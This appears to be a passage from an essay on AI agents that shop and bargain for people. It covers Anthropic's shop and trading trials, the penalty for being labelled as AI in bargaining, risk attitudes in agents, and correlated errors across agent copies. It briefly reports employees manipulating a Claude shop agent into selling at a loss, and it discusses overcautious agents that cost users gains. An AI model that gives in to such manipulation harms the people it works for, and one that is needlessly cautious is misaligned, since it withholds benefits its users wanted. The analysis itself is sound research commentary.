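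In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small office shop. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how mischievous employees goaded the accommodating agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder reports that better software and more bureaucracy later made the shop profitable, though people could still manipulate it. The customers were AI specialists having fun, and Anthropic has long since replaced the model that made those losses, but added procedure plausibly helps. For example, a minimum price that the agent can't override would work like the final safety check in Waymo's cars.

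Being firm doesn't remove the disadvantage of being known as a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, which any two could agree to split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but everyone was human, and players did not see their own label. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, as the Maryland study with the marked Cadillac did.

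This time the label affected players' earnings. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.73 a round and those labelled as human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "AI" 2.4 points in their opening proposals and the "human" 3.3. Most of the earnings gap came from AI-labelled players getting worse terms, and the rest came from their being left out of deals.

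Godazgar and colleagues had also predicted that people would keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an "AI", but the difference was too small to be sure of. Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference to its earnings. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* likewise found that people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI, including when a person had delegated the decision to it. Someone who sends an agent to bargain may therefore get a worse deal because other people lack sympathy for machines.

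When software agents bargain with each other, their ability may matter more than how aggressively they are told to bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. In two of the four markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after adjusting for higher asking prices, though a trial this small could have missed a modest effect.

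### Whose attitude to risk should an agent have?

Suppose two people prefer a new restaurant that takes no bookings to a mediocre one that does, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. One will try the new restaurant and the other will book the mediocre one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses this example to show that an agent needs an attitude to risk as well as knowledge of its user's tastes. An attitude to risk is how much weight to give bad outcomes compared with good ones.

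They describe two ways to give an agent an attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, as a personal assistant might. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude set by its developer, and users choose from a menu of tools, as savers choose between investment funds. In one menu of funds, a conservative portfolio grew by 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one grew by 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44%. A setting called "Mad Max" doesn't come with figures like these, so users can't see what they are choosing.

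The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a developer who doesn't know what a user wants should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. For example, a carpool driver who discovers broken seat belts would need the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution can also harm users, since an overcautious financial agent deprives its user of gains that the user would have accepted the risk to pursue. Buchak's rule seems right for injuries and other irreversible losses. It is less convincing for small, repeated purchases, where an agent that always avoids risk may cost its user more than an occasional mistake would.

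Copying the user's attitude to risk is also difficult. People's answers about imaginary gambles predict their real choices poorly, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that asking people to describe their general attitude to risk is more reliable, though coarse. Even these descriptions may mislead, because riders in Basu's simulator often misidentified their own driving style.

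An agent that perfectly copied its user's attitudes to risk could still endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a car that drives 30 mph over the limit because its passenger hates being late. The passenger's caution about punctuality puts everyone else on the road at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers limit the attitudes an agent can adopt. This is the strongest part of their case, because a user can accept a risk to their own savings but can't accept a risk to safety on a stranger's behalf.

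A software agent will have some attitude to risk even if its developers don't choose one. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that certain models were consistently cautious or bold across navigation, medical and financial tasks. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models in an auction experiment set similar prices whether they were told to avoid risk or told nothing about it.

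*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can use further training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk, which testers can then check on new choices. The experiment covered investment portfolios, so a developer would need to check the model again before relying on it to book flights or order medicines.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

The case for firmness is much stronger in bargaining than on the road. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car risks being hit, which limits how far people will exploit even a cautious car. Someone who bullies a software purchasing agent risks nothing comparable and can try again every day. The agent can also refuse a bad price without endangering anyone, and the other side usually loses only a sale, whereas an assertive car puts bystanders at risk to save its passenger a few seconds.

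Drivers also have a settled body of law to follow. Seoul's delivery robots began work under a two-year exemption from traffic rules, and Anthropic says that legal frameworks don't yet exist for AI models that trade on people's behalf. Developers of these systems have no equivalent of the Highway Code, so more depends on the standards they choose.

Most of these settings also lack a standard measure like crashes per mile. Suppose a person makes 100 purchases a year and regrets 2 in every 1,000, while an agent makes 1,000 purchases a year for that person and gets 1 in every 1,000 wrong. The agent's error rate per purchase is half the person's, but it makes five times as many bad purchases a year. Both figures are correct, but a company that published only the first would be hiding the increase in bad purchases. Good records of how often people make such mistakes are also rare.

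Errors are harder to offset when an agent has identical copies. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails. Many people would refuse a single toss, which has a 50% chance of losing money. Over 100 separate tosses, the chance of losing money is only about 7%, so an agent that makes many decisions has less reason to be cautious. But if 100 copies of the agent all bet on the same toss, they have a 50% chance of losing $75,000 in total.

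Waymo's school-bus fault was an error of this kind, because one software release spread it across the fleet. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly argues that using agents to buy supplies for companies multiplies systematic errors along with gains. Some evidence suggests, however, that agents won't all behave alike. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for their own agents, and the results varied more than when people negotiated directly. But different instructions may not protect against a shared flaw, since Waymo's cars were carrying different people to different places when they passed the buses.

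### What carries over

Developers can still say openly which kind of human they want a machine to match. A delivery robot might be held to the standard of a careful courier on foot, and a financial agent to that of a competent adviser bound by professional rules, a model Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest. Matching the average person would be as weak a standard for these machines as it is for automated vehicles, and requiring an agent to be "helpful" is no more precise than requiring a driver to be "careful and competent".

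Designers should also expect people to adapt to robots and software agents, though not always by taking advantage of them. People in Seoul made way for robots, and players cooperated with agents that were fair but not endlessly generous. A useful trial would run for months in the country where the machine will operate, with people who know they are dealing with a machine. Godazgar and colleagues saw little change in the pay gap over ten rounds, but all ten took place in a single session.

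Harm to third parties should be counted wherever robots and software agents are used, and it may not involve a collision. Bus passengers can fall when the driver brakes for a robot, and people without agents can lose a flat or a concert ticket to someone whose agent was faster. Complaints won't reveal all of this harm. In Anthropic's market, people rated deals made by the weaker and stronger models as equally fair, and only a comparison of prices showed who had lost money.
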